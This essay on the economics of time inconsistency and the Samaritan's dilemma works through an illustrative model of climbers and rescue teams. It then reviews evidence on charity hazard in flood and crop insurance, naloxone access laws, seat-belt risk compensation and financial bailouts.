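The term that the consistent policy leaves out is the effect of expected policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by the effect on S of a small change in those decisions. If either effect is zero, the best plan is also the one the government will want to carry out.

Future policy affects people's current decisions only if they foresee it. Kydland and Prescott accepted that control theory would be the right tool if people formed expectations mechanically from past experience. If the families in the levee example always expected no levee, only four would build, the government would protect two, and the total cost would be 4. That is half the cost of the best plan available when citizens foresee what the government will do. But Kydland and Prescott replied that partial foresight is enough to cause trouble. People need only predict that a valley full of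 houses is likely to get a levee, not how high it will be.

The private choice must also come before the policy and be hard to undo. If families could move their houses for free, a refusal to build the levee would send them to higher ground, and the government would not mind refusing. Chari showed how much the order matters with a model in which the government taxes savings and wages. Suppose each unit people save grows to 1.25. If the government fixes its taxes before people save, it can take 20 percent of the proceeds. Savers get back what they put in, so they lose nothing by saving, and in the model they save everything they have. If the government sets taxes afterwards, it will take all the savings, because taxing savings that already exist discourages nobody. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to raise all its money from wages, which discourages work.

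The planner abandons the best plan only if it is also free to choose again. Even then, concern for its reputation may keep it to the plan if it will face the same people many times. In King's model, a government that could commit in advance to building no dam would get the best outcome no matter how many citizens there were.

The remaining condition is that the planner lacks a better tool. Economists had come to believe that the problem disappears if and only if a government raises all its money through lump-sum taxes, which take a fixed amount from people whatever they do. Hillier and Malcomson (1984), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Rational Expectations, and Optimal Government Policy*, showed that lump-sum taxes are neither necessary nor sufficient when people differ from one another. They traced the inconsistency to a shortage of suitable policy instruments. On the flood plain, the missing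 instrument is the law against building, which lets the government control x₁ directly.

Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, reached a similar conclusion about taxes in economies where the government serves a single representative consumer. She also proved that a government that can bring about the best outcome technology allows will carry it through. The square bracket in the optimal condition suggests why. If people are already doing what is best for society, a small change in their behaviour gains nothing, so the bracket is zero and the government loses nothing by ignoring it. She found that the problem also disappears if consumers take account of the limits their own choices put on the government. King's lone citizen is in much the same position, since he knows he would pay for the dam himself.

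These results show that the problem arises only when expectations of future outcomes affect what people do now and the planner has no other way of getting them to do what is best. *Time Consistent Institutional Design*, a paper by economists at Cambridge and Oxford, gives a common but broader description, in which the problem arises whenever such expectations affect what people do now.

### Floods that nobody foresaw

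The main objection to rules is that nobody can write one for events nobody has imagined. Buol and Vaughan gave the example of a river that seldom floods but one year sweeps away the houses beside it. Officials with discretion could compensate the owners, who had taken no obvious risk, while a rule against all relief would deny them help along with people who had ignored warnings.

A conditional rule could make an exception for rivers with no history of flooding. More generally, if nobody could have foreseen a flood, nobody built in its path in the hope of a bailout, so ∂X₁/∂π₂ is zero and helping the victims encourages no carelessness. Discretion therefore does the least harm in the cases where its defenders most want it. Buol and Vaughan similarly argued that an official known for keeping his word could pay for a once-in-a-millennium flood without setting off a rush to build on flood plains.

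Somebody has to decide, after the water has risen, whether a flood was ordinary or exceptional. By then the government wants to help, so it has a reason to call every flood exceptional. Fischer weighed the benefits of flexibility against the harm from inconsistency, and thought that much depends on how fully anyone can describe possible events in advance. Where officials can measure the danger, a law can set the limits of their discretion. Since 1991, American bank supervisors have had discretion over a bank whose capital is above certain thresholds, but the law requires specific action when capital falls below them.

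People may come to expect exceptions even when the law allows none. Britain's Bank Act of 1844 limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. According to Fischer, the Bank exceeded the limit in several later crises to lend freely, and Parliament typically passed an act afterwards to protect it from the legal consequences.

Kydland and Prescott wanted institutions that would make policy rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception leaves most of a rule about tax rates or the money supply intact, but it would leave very little of a rule against rescue, because every call for rescue is an emergency.

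## When the expectation of rescue does harm: a worked model

A rescue team that answers every emergency makes climbers less careful, but it also saves lives. Whether the harm outweighs the good depends on the costs of care and rescue and on how well care works. The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. It combines Buchanan's helper, who wants to help once somebody is in need, with Kydland and Prescott's order of events, in which people act on what they expect the planner to do later.

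A climber chooses whether to take care, meaning to carry a second stove and turn back in time. Care costs him k in effort and missed summits, and it cuts his chance of an accident from p to q. An accident costs him L if nobody comes. If a rescue team comes, the flight costs the team c, including the danger to its crew, and the climber still suffers a smaller loss r, perhaps because the helicopter sometimes arrives too late. The team gives the climber's losses the same weight as its own costs. Both sides know all six numbers, and the team can check whether he packed the second stove.

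### The cost the climber leaves out

After an accident, a flight costs the team c and spares the climber L − r, so the team goes out whenever L − r exceeds c. A climber who foresees this expects to lose pr if he is careless and k + qr if he is careful. He takes care only if

k < (p − q)r

But each accident costs the climber and the team r + c between them, so care is worth its cost to both together whenever

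k < (p − q)(r + c)

The climber ignores the cost of the flight. If k falls between the two limits, he skips precautions that would have saved him and the rescuer more in total than they cost him.

Suppose that care costs 8 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. An accident costs the climber 1,000 without rescue and 10 with it, and a rescue flight costs the team 200. The team will fly because doing so spares the climber 990, and it would fly even if it gave his losses only a quarter of the weight of its own costs. Knowing this, the climber expects care to save him only 0.95, less than the 8 it costs, so he packs light instead of taking care. Care would have reduced the expected cost of accidents and rescue to the two of them by 19.95.

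| | Climber's expected cost | Team's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** (he is careless, the team flies) | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| **Believed blanket refusal** (he is careful, nobody flies) | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| **Care and rescue** (he is careful, the team still flies) | 8.05 | 1 | 9.05 |

The best outcome is a careful climber with a team that will still come for him, and discretion wastes 11.95 compared with that. The waste arises because expecting a rescue flight changes what climbers pack, which raises accidents from 5 to 100 per thousand climbs. In Kydland and Prescott's equations, a planner with discretion leaves out this effect.

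The climber prefers discretion as long as other people pay for the flights. If 300 identical climbers fund the team through their permits, each pays a fee of 20 on top of his own expected loss of 1. A climber who took care would spend 8 to reduce his expected loss by 0.95 and his fee by about 0.06. So none of them takes care, and each loses 21. If they had believed that rescue would be refused, each would have lost 13.

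### Careful climbers have accidents too

Now suppose that care is less effective and cuts the chance of an accident only to 2 percent. A blanket refusal that climbers believe then costs 28, made up of 8 for the care and 20 for the accidents that nobody attends. Discretion still costs 21, because climbers who expect rescue take no care and so aren't affected by how well it works. The refusal gets every climber to pack the second stove, as the team wanted, but it costs more than discretion.

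The two policies cost the same when k + qL equals p(r + c), here at q = 0.013. Care would therefore have to prevent at least 87 percent of accidents for a blanket refusal to beat discretion. Above that value of q, the team has the preferences of Buchanan's active Samaritan. Care combined with rescue is the best outcome whether q is above or below 0.013, and its total cost is 12.2 when q is 2 percent.

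Blanket refusal also beats discretion only if rescue is expensive. With q back at 0.5 percent, a flight must cost more than 120, or 12 percent of the loss from an unrescued accident. If L stands for a death, fuel and wages would come nowhere near this, so the flight would have to put the crew in serious danger. The waste shrinks as the cost of a flight falls, and would be zero if rescue cost nothing.

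Even where blanket refusal has the lower total cost, more climbers may die under it. Suppose again that L is a death and that r = 10 means one rescued climber in a hundred dies anyway. Under discretion, a thousand climbers have a hundred accidents and one climber dies. Under blanket refusal, they have five accidents and all five victims die. Refusal has the lower total cost only because it spares the crew the danger and expense of 100 flights.

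Clark and Lee made the stronger claim that rescue could raise the number of deaths among climbers. In this model it does so only when between 5 and about 8.4 percent of rescued climbers die. Below that range, the team saves more climbers than carelessness kills, and above it, the danger is enough to make climbers take care despite the team. At 6 percent, six climbers in a thousand die with a rescue service and five without one. If careful climbers still have a 2 percent chance of an accident, there is no such range. The claim is more plausible if climbers overestimate the chance that the helicopter will save them, because they would then stay careless at higher death rates.

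### How sure the climber has to be

So far the climber has been certain that the team will come. With the original numbers, he takes care if he thinks there is more than a 7.5 percent chance that it won't, because that raises his expected loss from an accident from 10 to about 84. The trailhead notice would therefore work if he thought it had a one in thirteen chance of being true.

More generally, a climber will take any precaution that is worth its cost to him and the rescuer combined if he thinks the chance of being left on the mountain is above c/(L − r), which is about one in five here. An unrescued accident is so much worse for him than a rescued one that he needs to be very confident of rescue before he becomes careless. An occasional storm that grounds the helicopter may therefore prevent much of the carelessness that a blanket refusal would prevent.

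The team could imitate the storm by staying at home for one call in thirteen, chosen at random. If climbers believed this, the total cost would be about 9.35, close to the best possible. But when a climber's call was one of those chosen, the team would still prefer to spend 200 to spare him a loss of 990, so this promise would be as hard to keep as any other.

### Spending early to attract help

Economists have mostly modelled the problem using savings. A recipient decides how much to spend now and how much to keep for later, knowing that somebody who cares about him will top up whatever he has left. He spends too much early on, so he is poorer than he needed to be when his helper steps in.

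Lagerlöf (2002), in *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma*, uses a simple version in which the helper and the recipient start with equal sums and each extra pound of spending brings less benefit than the last. The recipient lives for two periods, and the helper gives him money in the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each starts with 100 pounds, that the recipient gives later spending half the weight of present spending, and that the helper gives his wellbeing half the weight of her own spending. If he saves nothing, she gives him 20 pounds. For every pound he saves, she gives 80 pence less, which Lagerlöf describes as an implicit tax on saving. He therefore spends all 100 pounds in the first period and lives on her 20 in the second.

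If his saving could not affect the 20 pounds, he would save 20 of his own and have 40 to spend in the second period. She would pay the same, he would be better off by his own judgment, and she would be happier because she cares about him. So the squanderer and his helper both lose from the way things turn out, whereas the careless climber gains at the team's expense.

To fix this, the helper would have to guarantee the recipient 20 pounds even if he saves. But once he has saved, she will want to give him only 4, because he needs less, so he can't trust the guarantee. She would do better still by refusing him any gift, and he would then save a third of his money. That would leave him worse off than when he squandered it, though, and if he did squander it, she would still want to give him the 20 pounds.

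*Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) is an early formal account of this kind of free riding. It considers pairs who care about each other's welfare or have other overlapping concerns, such as a social bureau and its client, and shows that one can exploit the other's concern, with socially inefficient results. It also discusses compulsory social security as a way to reduce the problem by forcing people to save more than they otherwise would.

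*Blast from the past* (Barczyk and Kredler, 2021) models a parent and a child of middling wealth who decide at the same time how much to save. The outcome can depend on what they expect, because the model has two equilibria. In the "virtuous" one, both expect the child to manage alone, so he saves. In the "rotten" one, both expect him to need help, so he spends.

Barczyk and Kredler also studied what happens if the parent can make a gift before the child decides how much to save. They found that the parent can use such a gift as a "shot to autarky", giving the child just enough to make living on his own savings more attractive than squandering and waiting for help. Economists had thought that an early gift made sense only for a child too poor to borrow.

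In the example with invented numbers, a recipient with slightly less than 135 pounds saves nothing, and one with slightly more saves 45. If he has 130, he spends it all and the helper later gives him 20. If she instead gives him 5 early, he saves and needs nothing more. Both are then better off than if he had spent everything.

This makes the dilemma look less severe than in models where help always comes last. In Barczyk and Kredler's rough numerical comparison, solving the model correctly produced fewer families in the dilemma and higher savings. They warn, however, that the early gift is hard to sustain when the relationship has no fixed end. The child may spend it and ask again, and a parent who loves him will pay again. Because she expects this, she does not make the gift.

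The harm can be worse when several recipients depend on one helper. In *Governmental Transfers Can Reduce a Moral Hazard Problem*, Glazer and Kondo (2010) modelled a donor with two selfish relatives. She evens out what they have to live on, so whoever saves less draws money away from the other. Each therefore saves little, and one who values the future less than the present even borrows. They showed that a government can make the donor and both recipients better off by taxing her and paying each recipient a fixed sum, even if the total is smaller than the gifts she would otherwise have made. This works because the donor cannot take the fixed sum from the relative who saved and give it to the one who did not.

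A recipient may also do better by saving than by squandering if the helper doesn't know how needy he is. In another of Lagerlöf's examples, the recipient is either rich or poor and the helper cannot tell which. She gives more to a squanderer if she thinks he is poor. In one equilibrium, only the rich squander, so she assumes any squanderer is rich and gives him little. A poor recipient is then better off saving, even though savers get nothing from her. If most recipients are poor, there is another equilibrium in which everybody squanders. In Lagerlöf's fuller model, the needier recipient saves more than he would if his need were known, because saving shows that he will need money later. He may even save too much if the helper is very generous. The usual prediction of overspending therefore depends partly on the assumption that the helper knows exactly how needy the recipient is.

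### The rotten kid

Becker's rotten kid theorem, published in 1974, a year before Buchanan's essay, seems to contradict this. Bergstrom (2005) sets out the reasoning in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*. The head of the family gives money to every other member, so she decides how much each has to spend, and she gives them all more when the family as a whole is richer. A selfish child therefore does best by maximizing the family's total income, even if this lowers his own earnings.

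Suppose a parent earns 100 and her child earns 20, and she always tops up his income to a third of the family's total, so he ends up with 40. He could earn another 10 by doing something that costs her 30. Family income would then fall from 120 to 100, and his share from 40 to about 33, so he doesn't do it. But if she had given him a fixed 20 in advance, he would have done it and ended up with 50, leaving her with 50 instead of 80.

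The parent doesn't have to threaten him or commit to anything, because after he has acted she wants to give him exactly the amount that makes selfishness unprofitable. According to the abstract of Bergstrom's 1989 paper *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, the theorem does not require the parent to commit to an incentive scheme, but it does require transferable utility. This means roughly that wellbeing can pass from one person to another at a fixed rate, as money does.

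Bergstrom argues that the theorem fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism". For example, a child who enjoys leisure as well as money can take too much leisure in order to attract a bigger gift. The theorem also fails when children choose between spending now and later, or when a family faces an all-or-nothing decision such as whether to move house.

Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, model both effects in one family. They extended Becker's model from one period to two, and gave the child a savings decision as well as an action that affects everyone's income. If the parent will make a gift in the second period, the child takes the action that is best for family income, as Becker predicted, but saves too little, as Buchanan's argument suggests. They concluded that "rotten kids actually act rotten in at least one dimension".

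### Moving first or moving last

Moving first works well for the helper when a small change in the recipient's behaviour affects nobody else. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) slightly relaxes this condition from Dijkstra's 2002 paper by allowing effects on other people that cancel out.

Moving last gives the helper her best outcome if and only if the recipient cannot change how much of her own wellbeing she has to give up to improve his. Becker's child cannot change this, because an extra pound for him always costs the parent a pound. The squanderer can, because with 20 pounds to live on in the second period, he benefits twice as much from one more pound as he would with 40. By spending early, he reduces how much the helper has to give up to improve his wellbeing, and she responds by giving him more.

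The climber in the worked model fails both tests. His carelessness leaves the team worse off, and he can also make his wellbeing easier for the team to improve, since a flight is worth nothing to him if he is safe and 990 if he is stranded. Dijkstra's conditions apply to choices that people can adjust by small amounts. Extending them to a climber who either packs a stove or doesn't is therefore an inference, though the model's numbers are consistent with it.

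| | Does his choice affect others? | Can he make himself cheaper to help? | Order that gives the helper her best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Saving or working less** | No | Yes | First |
| **Becker's child, money only** | Yes | No | Last |
| **The careless climber** | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The total cost is 21 if the team decides after the accident, 21 if it promises in advance always to fly, and 13 if it promises never to. To bring the cost down to 9.05, the team needs a way to make the climber take account of the cost of the flight, which neither a sure promise of rescue nor a sure refusal provides.

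Dijkstra also applied the analysis to governments, which he treats as helpers who care about their citizens. A government can reach the best outcome only by committing itself if the conditions of the Samaritan's dilemma hold, but under Becker's conditions it reaches that outcome by choosing freely after people have acted. Kydland and Prescott's case against discretion therefore does not cover every planner who acts last. A government with discretion does well if people cannot profit by making themselves easier to help.

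It isn't clear how often that is so. Bergstrom thought that realistic families rarely satisfy the theorem's assumptions. But *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) describes some cases in which a child can change the price of his wellbeing and still has no reason to exploit this. These cases require the parent to be willing to do more for one child when another's wellbeing becomes more expensive to improve.

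### Insurance and soft budgets

Moral hazard in insurance usually arises because the insurer cannot see how careful its customers are. If it could check every warehouse daily, it could charge careless owners more or refuse to cover them, and most of the problem would go away. In the climber's case, the team can look in the pack, see that the stove is missing and predict the accident, and it will still fly to the rescue. Better information doesn't solve the problem if the helper is unwilling to act on it. In Lagerlöf's model, recipients even save more when the helper knows less about them.

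The Samaritan's dilemma can also stop people from buying insurance. *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy* (Coate, 1995) models rich people who care about the poor, and poor people who risk a loss. If the government gives the poor money, they may go without insurance and rely on private charity if the loss occurs. Coate argued that the government can avoid this by giving them insurance instead. Unlike an insurer's customers, who take less care because they have a contract, the poor in Coate's model can count on other people's kindness without one.

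The Hungarian economist János Kornai described something similar in socialist economies, where state firms overspent because they expected the state to cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Lindbeck and Weibull interpreted their own result as a soft budget constraint between two units of an organisation, where one overspends because it knows the other has a stake in its survival.

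The same problem can arise without benevolence. Suppose a bank has lent money to a failing firm. If it refuses to lend more, it will recover 30, but if it lends another 20, it will recover 60. The bank lends the 20 because it comes out 10 ahead, and a manager who expected this had less reason to keep costs down. In the climber model, L was the climber's loss, and the team minded because it cared about him. Here the bank stands to lose its own money, but the rest of the reasoning is the same. A firm can therefore have a soft budget constraint even if its lender does not care what happens to its owners.

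The difference affects which solutions work. The bank could remove its temptation to lend more by selling the loan to someone who would gain nothing from further lending. A rescue team could give its helicopter to another organisation, but the new owners would also fly if they cared about the climber. Parents face the same difficulty, and Lindbeck and Nyberg describe one response in *Raising Children to Work Hard*. Parents who love their child cannot credibly threaten to withdraw support, so they have a reason to bring him up to feel that he ought to work, which makes them less likely to have to carry out the threat.

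## What the evidence says about people who expect rescue

The climber in the worked model knows exactly how likely he is to need rescue and packs accordingly. To find out whether real people do the same, economists have mostly studied floods and farming, where governments record who received aid and who bought insurance. They call it charity hazard when people buy less insurance because they expect aid after a disaster.

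Charity hazard is hard to measure because aid tends to go to places at high risk of disaster. A flood can leave a family with both a government grant and a new reason to buy insurance, so a simple comparison could show that people who receive aid buy more insurance, even if aid discourages them from buying it. Many studies try to avoid this problem with an instrumental variable, something that changes how much aid people receive or expect but does not otherwise affect whether they insure. Local politics may serve as one if a district with a well-placed representative receives more aid than another district after the same flood.

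### Flood insurance

Most American flood insurance comes from a federal programme that Congress set up in 1968. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the programme as an attempt to escape the Samaritan's dilemma. Many homeowners still don't have flood insurance. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, it did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and by late January 2018 flood insurance had paid out only $4.9 billion.

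Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, compared households' flood insurance purchases between 2000 and 2011 with records of federal grants and low-interest loans to disaster victims. Grants reduced the average coverage people bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000, about 3 percent, while loans had no systematic effect.

The average flood grant was $2,984, so coverage fell by more than the grant. But people gave up the coverage they were least likely to need. Average coverage, inferred from these figures, was about $150,000, and a household that cuts this to $145,000 gets a smaller payout only if a flood does more than $145,000 of damage.

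Kousky and colleagues found no change in the number of households with a policy, probably because anyone who accepts a grant has to buy one. They could not tell how many households would have gone without insurance if the rule had not existed. They warned that larger grants might have different effects, and a summary of their earlier findings, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?*, reported a stronger effect for larger grants. These grants are a weak test of how people behave when they expect rescue from nearly all the harm, because a family with a wrecked house and a cheque for $3,000 still bears most of the loss, whereas rescue cuts the climber's loss from 1,000 to 10.

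Landry, Turner and Petrolia (2021), in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance*, measured the aid people expected as well as the aid they received. They used a September 2010 online survey of property owners near the Gulf Coast and excluded households that might already have received individual disaster aid, because the rules could have required those households to buy insurance. A third of the remaining 548 households had flood insurance. People who expected to be eligible for home repair grants were between 25 and 42 percent less likely to have it. The researchers estimated that charity hazard could account for 817,000 uninsured homes in the United States.

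The result depends heavily on the instrumental variables, which were each area's history of aid and its political representation. An earlier study of the same survey, which did not use them, found that people who expected aid were more likely to insure. Residents may also learn from a county's history of aid how often storms hit, which would affect their insurance decisions whether or not they expected aid. Landry and colleagues also counted anyone who rated their chances of a grant at 3 or more out of 5 as expecting aid. This group made up 62 percent of the sample and included people who picked the middle of the scale.

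By contrast, *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US*, also an American study, covered 1,158 counties from 2016 to 2020 and found more insurance after aid. In the year after a county received a federal payout, it had 5.2 percent more flood policies, and their total insured value was 4.6 percent higher. The rule that aid recipients must buy insurance could explain this, or the flood itself could have frightened people into buying policies whether or not the government helped them.

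### Precautions and preparedness

A family that drops its flood insurance changes who pays for flood damage, but does not make a flood more likely or the water deeper. The climber's stove, by contrast, prevents harm, and there are fewer studies of precautions like that.

Landry and colleagues review several studies of people who expect aid. In flood-prone parts of New York City, homeowners who expected federal aid were less likely to raise their houses above flood level. In Germany, well-educated and cautious tenants who expected government relief did less to protect themselves, but homeowners who expected it did more. People who expect aid may differ from their neighbours in many other ways, so these patterns don't establish that expecting aid caused the difference.

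American farmers provide better evidence. Deryugina and Kirwan (2018), in *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, studied farmers who could buy subsidised crop insurance but had also seen Congress make frequent disaster payments. They concluded that farmers who expected such payments bought less insurance, and that the effect was large enough to matter for policy. Those farmers also spent less on inputs such as fertiliser and earned less from their crops, so part of the harvest was lost regardless of who paid for the insurance. The main weakness is that the study could not observe farmers' expectations and had to infer them from the pattern of payments.

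Raschky and Schwindt (2016), in *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, looked for the same effect in whole countries by testing whether those that had received more foreign aid in the past were worse prepared for disasters. They examined 5,089 major natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They concluded that past aid weakened governments' incentives to take protective measures, which made disasters more likely and more deadly. Disasters can become more likely because protective measures affect whether an event such as a cyclone turns into a disaster. The effect seemed stronger in poorer countries with weaker political institutions.

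Expecting aid can discourage governments from preparing for disasters, but aid can also pay for sea walls and warning systems. Raschky and Schwindt's earlier working paper, *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma*, allowed for both effects. Using deaths between 1980 and 2002 as a measure of preparedness, it found that the harmful effect outweighed the helpful one for storms, but the evidence for floods and earthquakes was mixed. Death tolls are a rough measure, and donors may give more to countries that were already badly prepared. Withholding aid would also punish the wrong people, because those who neglect preparation are usually not those who die.

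The cleanest test so far comes from a randomised experiment in western Mongolia, where some herding households received cash during the extreme winter of 2020/21 and others did not. Because recipients were chosen at random, they should not differ systematically from the other households. Roeckert, Mogge and colleagues (2026) found that the payments had a small effect on demand for livestock insurance, statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, one payment may not persuade a herder that more will follow, and a herder who doesn't expect help next winter has no reason to change his behaviour.

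### Naloxone

The drug naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose by restoring the victim's breathing. Somebody else usually has to give it because the victim is unconscious, so a drug user whose friends carry naloxone is in a position like the climber's. From about 2010, many American states passed laws that made naloxone easier to obtain, and some people worried that users would take more dangerous doses.

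States passed naloxone access laws at different times, and Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, used those differences to compare states before and after the laws. They found more opioid-related emergency room visits and theft after the laws, with no overall reduction in deaths. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14 percent.

Only part of this would be moral hazard, even if the laws caused all of it. Doleac and Mukherjee pointed out that naloxone also keeps users alive, and some of them overdose again, which increases emergency visits even if nobody takes a bigger risk than before. Visits also rise when a friend gives naloxone and then calls an ambulance for someone who would otherwise have died at home. States may also have passed these laws because overdoses were already rising. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was spreading through the Midwest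 in the same years, and its effects could be mistaken for those of the laws.

Other studies of the same laws reached the opposite conclusion. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) found that laws giving access to naloxone reduced opioid deaths by about a tenth, with no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. *Association Between State Laws Facilitating Pharmacy Distribution of Naloxone and Risk of Fatal Overdose* (Abouk, Pacula and Powell, 2019) separated the laws by type. Where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, fatal overdoses were about a third lower after three years, but weaker laws had little effect. Few states had passed the stronger kind, and pharmacies were still dispensing little naloxone at the time, so a fall that large probably had other causes too.

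A law may put very little naloxone into anyone's hands, so studies of places that handed it out are useful. Walley, Xuan and colleagues (2013) studied 19 Massachusetts communities where a programme trained drug users and their friends and families to use naloxone. Death rates from opioid overdose were 27 percent lower where fewer people had been trained and 46 percent lower where more had, compared with periods when a community had no programme. The programme did not assign communities at random, but naloxone seems unlikely to have made users so much more reckless that it caused more deaths than it prevented there.

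Naloxone would raise deaths only if it led to a very large increase in overdoses. If it cut the chance that an overdose is fatal by a third, overdoses would have to rise by half before deaths returned to their old level. Such a rise is unlikely for several reasons. Naloxone can cause severe withdrawal, so users have reason to avoid needing it. They cannot rely on it when they use drugs alone. And people with an addiction may not change their dose much in response to a small change in risk.

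### Risk compensation

A safety device can also make people bolder without a rescuer. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that drivers would respond to seat belts and other compulsory safety features by driving less carefully. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these features, but Peltzman estimated that less careful driving had offset almost all of this benefit. Some of his data suggested that deaths had fallen among people in cars but risen among pedestrians.

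Economists call this risk compensation. Like the climber, the driver takes less care because an accident will do them less harm. But no one decides after a crash whether a seat belt will protect the driver, so no one can go back on a promise to withhold help. There is therefore no time inconsistency, and the government that requires seat belts has no reason to regret its compassion later. Risk compensation is evidence about how people respond to protection, but not about helpers who cannot refuse. Naloxone involves both issues, because the drug works like a safety device but a bystander has to decide to use it.

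Later studies found less compensation than Peltzman did. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data on seat belt use in every American state. They found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless.

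Drivers do seem to respond to some devices. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that drivers of Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes took more risks than drivers of taxis without them, and had about as many accidents. Drivers may respond to better brakes because they feel them at every stop, whereas they notice the benefit of a seat belt only in a crash. Rescue is more like the seat belt, since most people never need it and have little idea how well it would work.

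### Whether helpers keep their refusals

The Samaritan's dilemma also requires that helpers be unable to refuse, and the evidence for this is easier to find. From 2015 to 2024, the United States subsidised crop insurance so generously that farmers received an average of $5.6 billion a year more than they paid in premiums (farmdoc daily, 2026). A government that offers such insurance in advance could reasonably refuse further help, but Congress provided extra money for disaster losses in every fiscal year from 2018 to 2025 except 2021 and 2024, almost $40 billion in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Bill Primer*.

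The government also made a smaller concession, letting farmers defer interest on unpaid insurance premiums in disaster years. This cost about $510 million between 2019 and 2023. ARPC (2025), a farm policy research centre, found that after four consecutive years people had begun to expect the concession. But it also makes insurance cheaper, so it may encourage farmers to buy more.

In March 2008 the US Federal Reserve helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns by financing its sale to a competitor. In September the authorities let a larger investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, the most famous refusal to rescue a firm in recent decades. But the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and within three weeks Congress had authorised $700 billion to support the financial system.

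Officials said they had no legal way to save Lehman because, unlike AIG, it lacked the collateral to secure a loan. Ball (2018) argued in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that Lehman had enough. If the officials were right, Lehman is weak evidence about their willingness to refuse. But the episode illustrates how much harm a refusal can do when people did not expect it. Lenders who had watched the rescue of Bear Stearns had some reason to think that Lehman was safe. In the worked model, the loss is 100 if nobody rescues a careless climber, 21 if the team flies, and 13 if he had believed the refusal and taken care.

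The European Union's treaties state that neither the Union nor its members shall take on another member's debts, yet in May 2010 the other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that a later rescue fund was lawful, partly because lending to a country under strict conditions is not the same as taking over its debts. For most of the years before the crisis, Greece had been able to borrow at nearly the same interest rate as Germany. Investors may have expected a bailout, or they may have misjudged the Greek economy. Any who expected full protection were wrong, since private bondholders lost more than half the face value of their bonds in 2012.

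Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above that limit. Regulators first said that depositors would receive only part of their uninsured money within the following week. Two days later, they announced that all depositors, but not shareholders, would be protected in full, because depositors' losses could start runs on other banks.

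When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US government abandoned the deposit insurance limit it had set in advance, but this isn't good evidence that depositors had counted on a rescue. Customers withdrew $42 billion the day before the bank closed, and someone sure of rescue would have had no reason to hurry. Many of them were companies that needed large balances to pay their staff, and some had loan agreements that required them to keep their accounts there.

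These three cases became famous partly because the helper gave in or suffered heavily for refusing. Refusals that hold attract less attention. When the First National Bank of Lindsay, a small bank in Oklahoma, failed in October 2024, the authorities initially paid depositors only half of their uninsured money and did not later guarantee the rest. The loss of a few million dollars threatened nobody else. In finance, then, whether rescuers keep refusing seems to depend less on sympathy for the victims than on how many other people the losses would harm. This makes a large bank's rescuers more like the lender with a failing borrower than like Buchanan's Samaritan.

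### Knowing about rescue and being able to take care

The measured effects range from nothing, in Mongolia, to a large fall in the chance of having insurance, on the Gulf Coast. These studies cover different kinds of rescue, so an average would mean little. Comparing the two American flood studies is more useful. Kousky and colleagues found that receiving a grant reduced coverage slightly, while Landry and colleagues found that expecting one reduced the number of policies much more. The gap may come partly from their methods, but it is also what one would expect if people overestimate the help they will get. A family might go without insurance because it hopes for a new house, then receive only $3,000.

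Unlike the climber, who could predict the team's behaviour, many people don't understand their own insurance. A 2017 survey cited by Landry and colleagues found that 43 percent of American households wrongly believed an ordinary homeowner's policy covers floods. Those households may go without flood insurance because they think they already have it, and announcing an end to disaster aid would not change their minds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly suggests that federal flood insurance would probably encourage carelessness if it weren't for quirks of human psychology.

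People must also be able to take a precaution before expecting rescue can lead them to skip it. A tenant cannot raise the house above flood level, a villager cannot build a sea wall alone, and a person with an addiction may be unable to stop. In the worked model, such people have a very high cost of care, so withdrawing rescue would leave them without help and make them no more careful. The evidence for charity hazard is strongest for decisions such as how much insurance a farmer buys, where the person choosing knows the helper's record, can easily act on it and risks only money. It is weakest for naloxone, where withholding rescue would lead to deaths.

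## How a helper can bind itself, and how it can avoid having to

If people take less care because they expect rescue, a helper can try to make its refusals credible, or it can keep rescuing everybody and make carelessness more expensive. In the climber's case, sending a bill works better than refusing to come.

### Giving up the means to help

The team that sold its helicopter made the kind of move that is central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy. He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, as long as the other side sees this in time to change its plans and the bargainer cannot reverse it.

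Governments often reverse a decision to stop giving aid. Cook County, which includes Chicago, stopped giving relief to poor people in their own homes in 1848 and again in 1851 (Skarbek 2014, *The Chicago Fire of 1871*), so it must have resumed in between. In 1873 it spent $170,000 on the same kind of relief.

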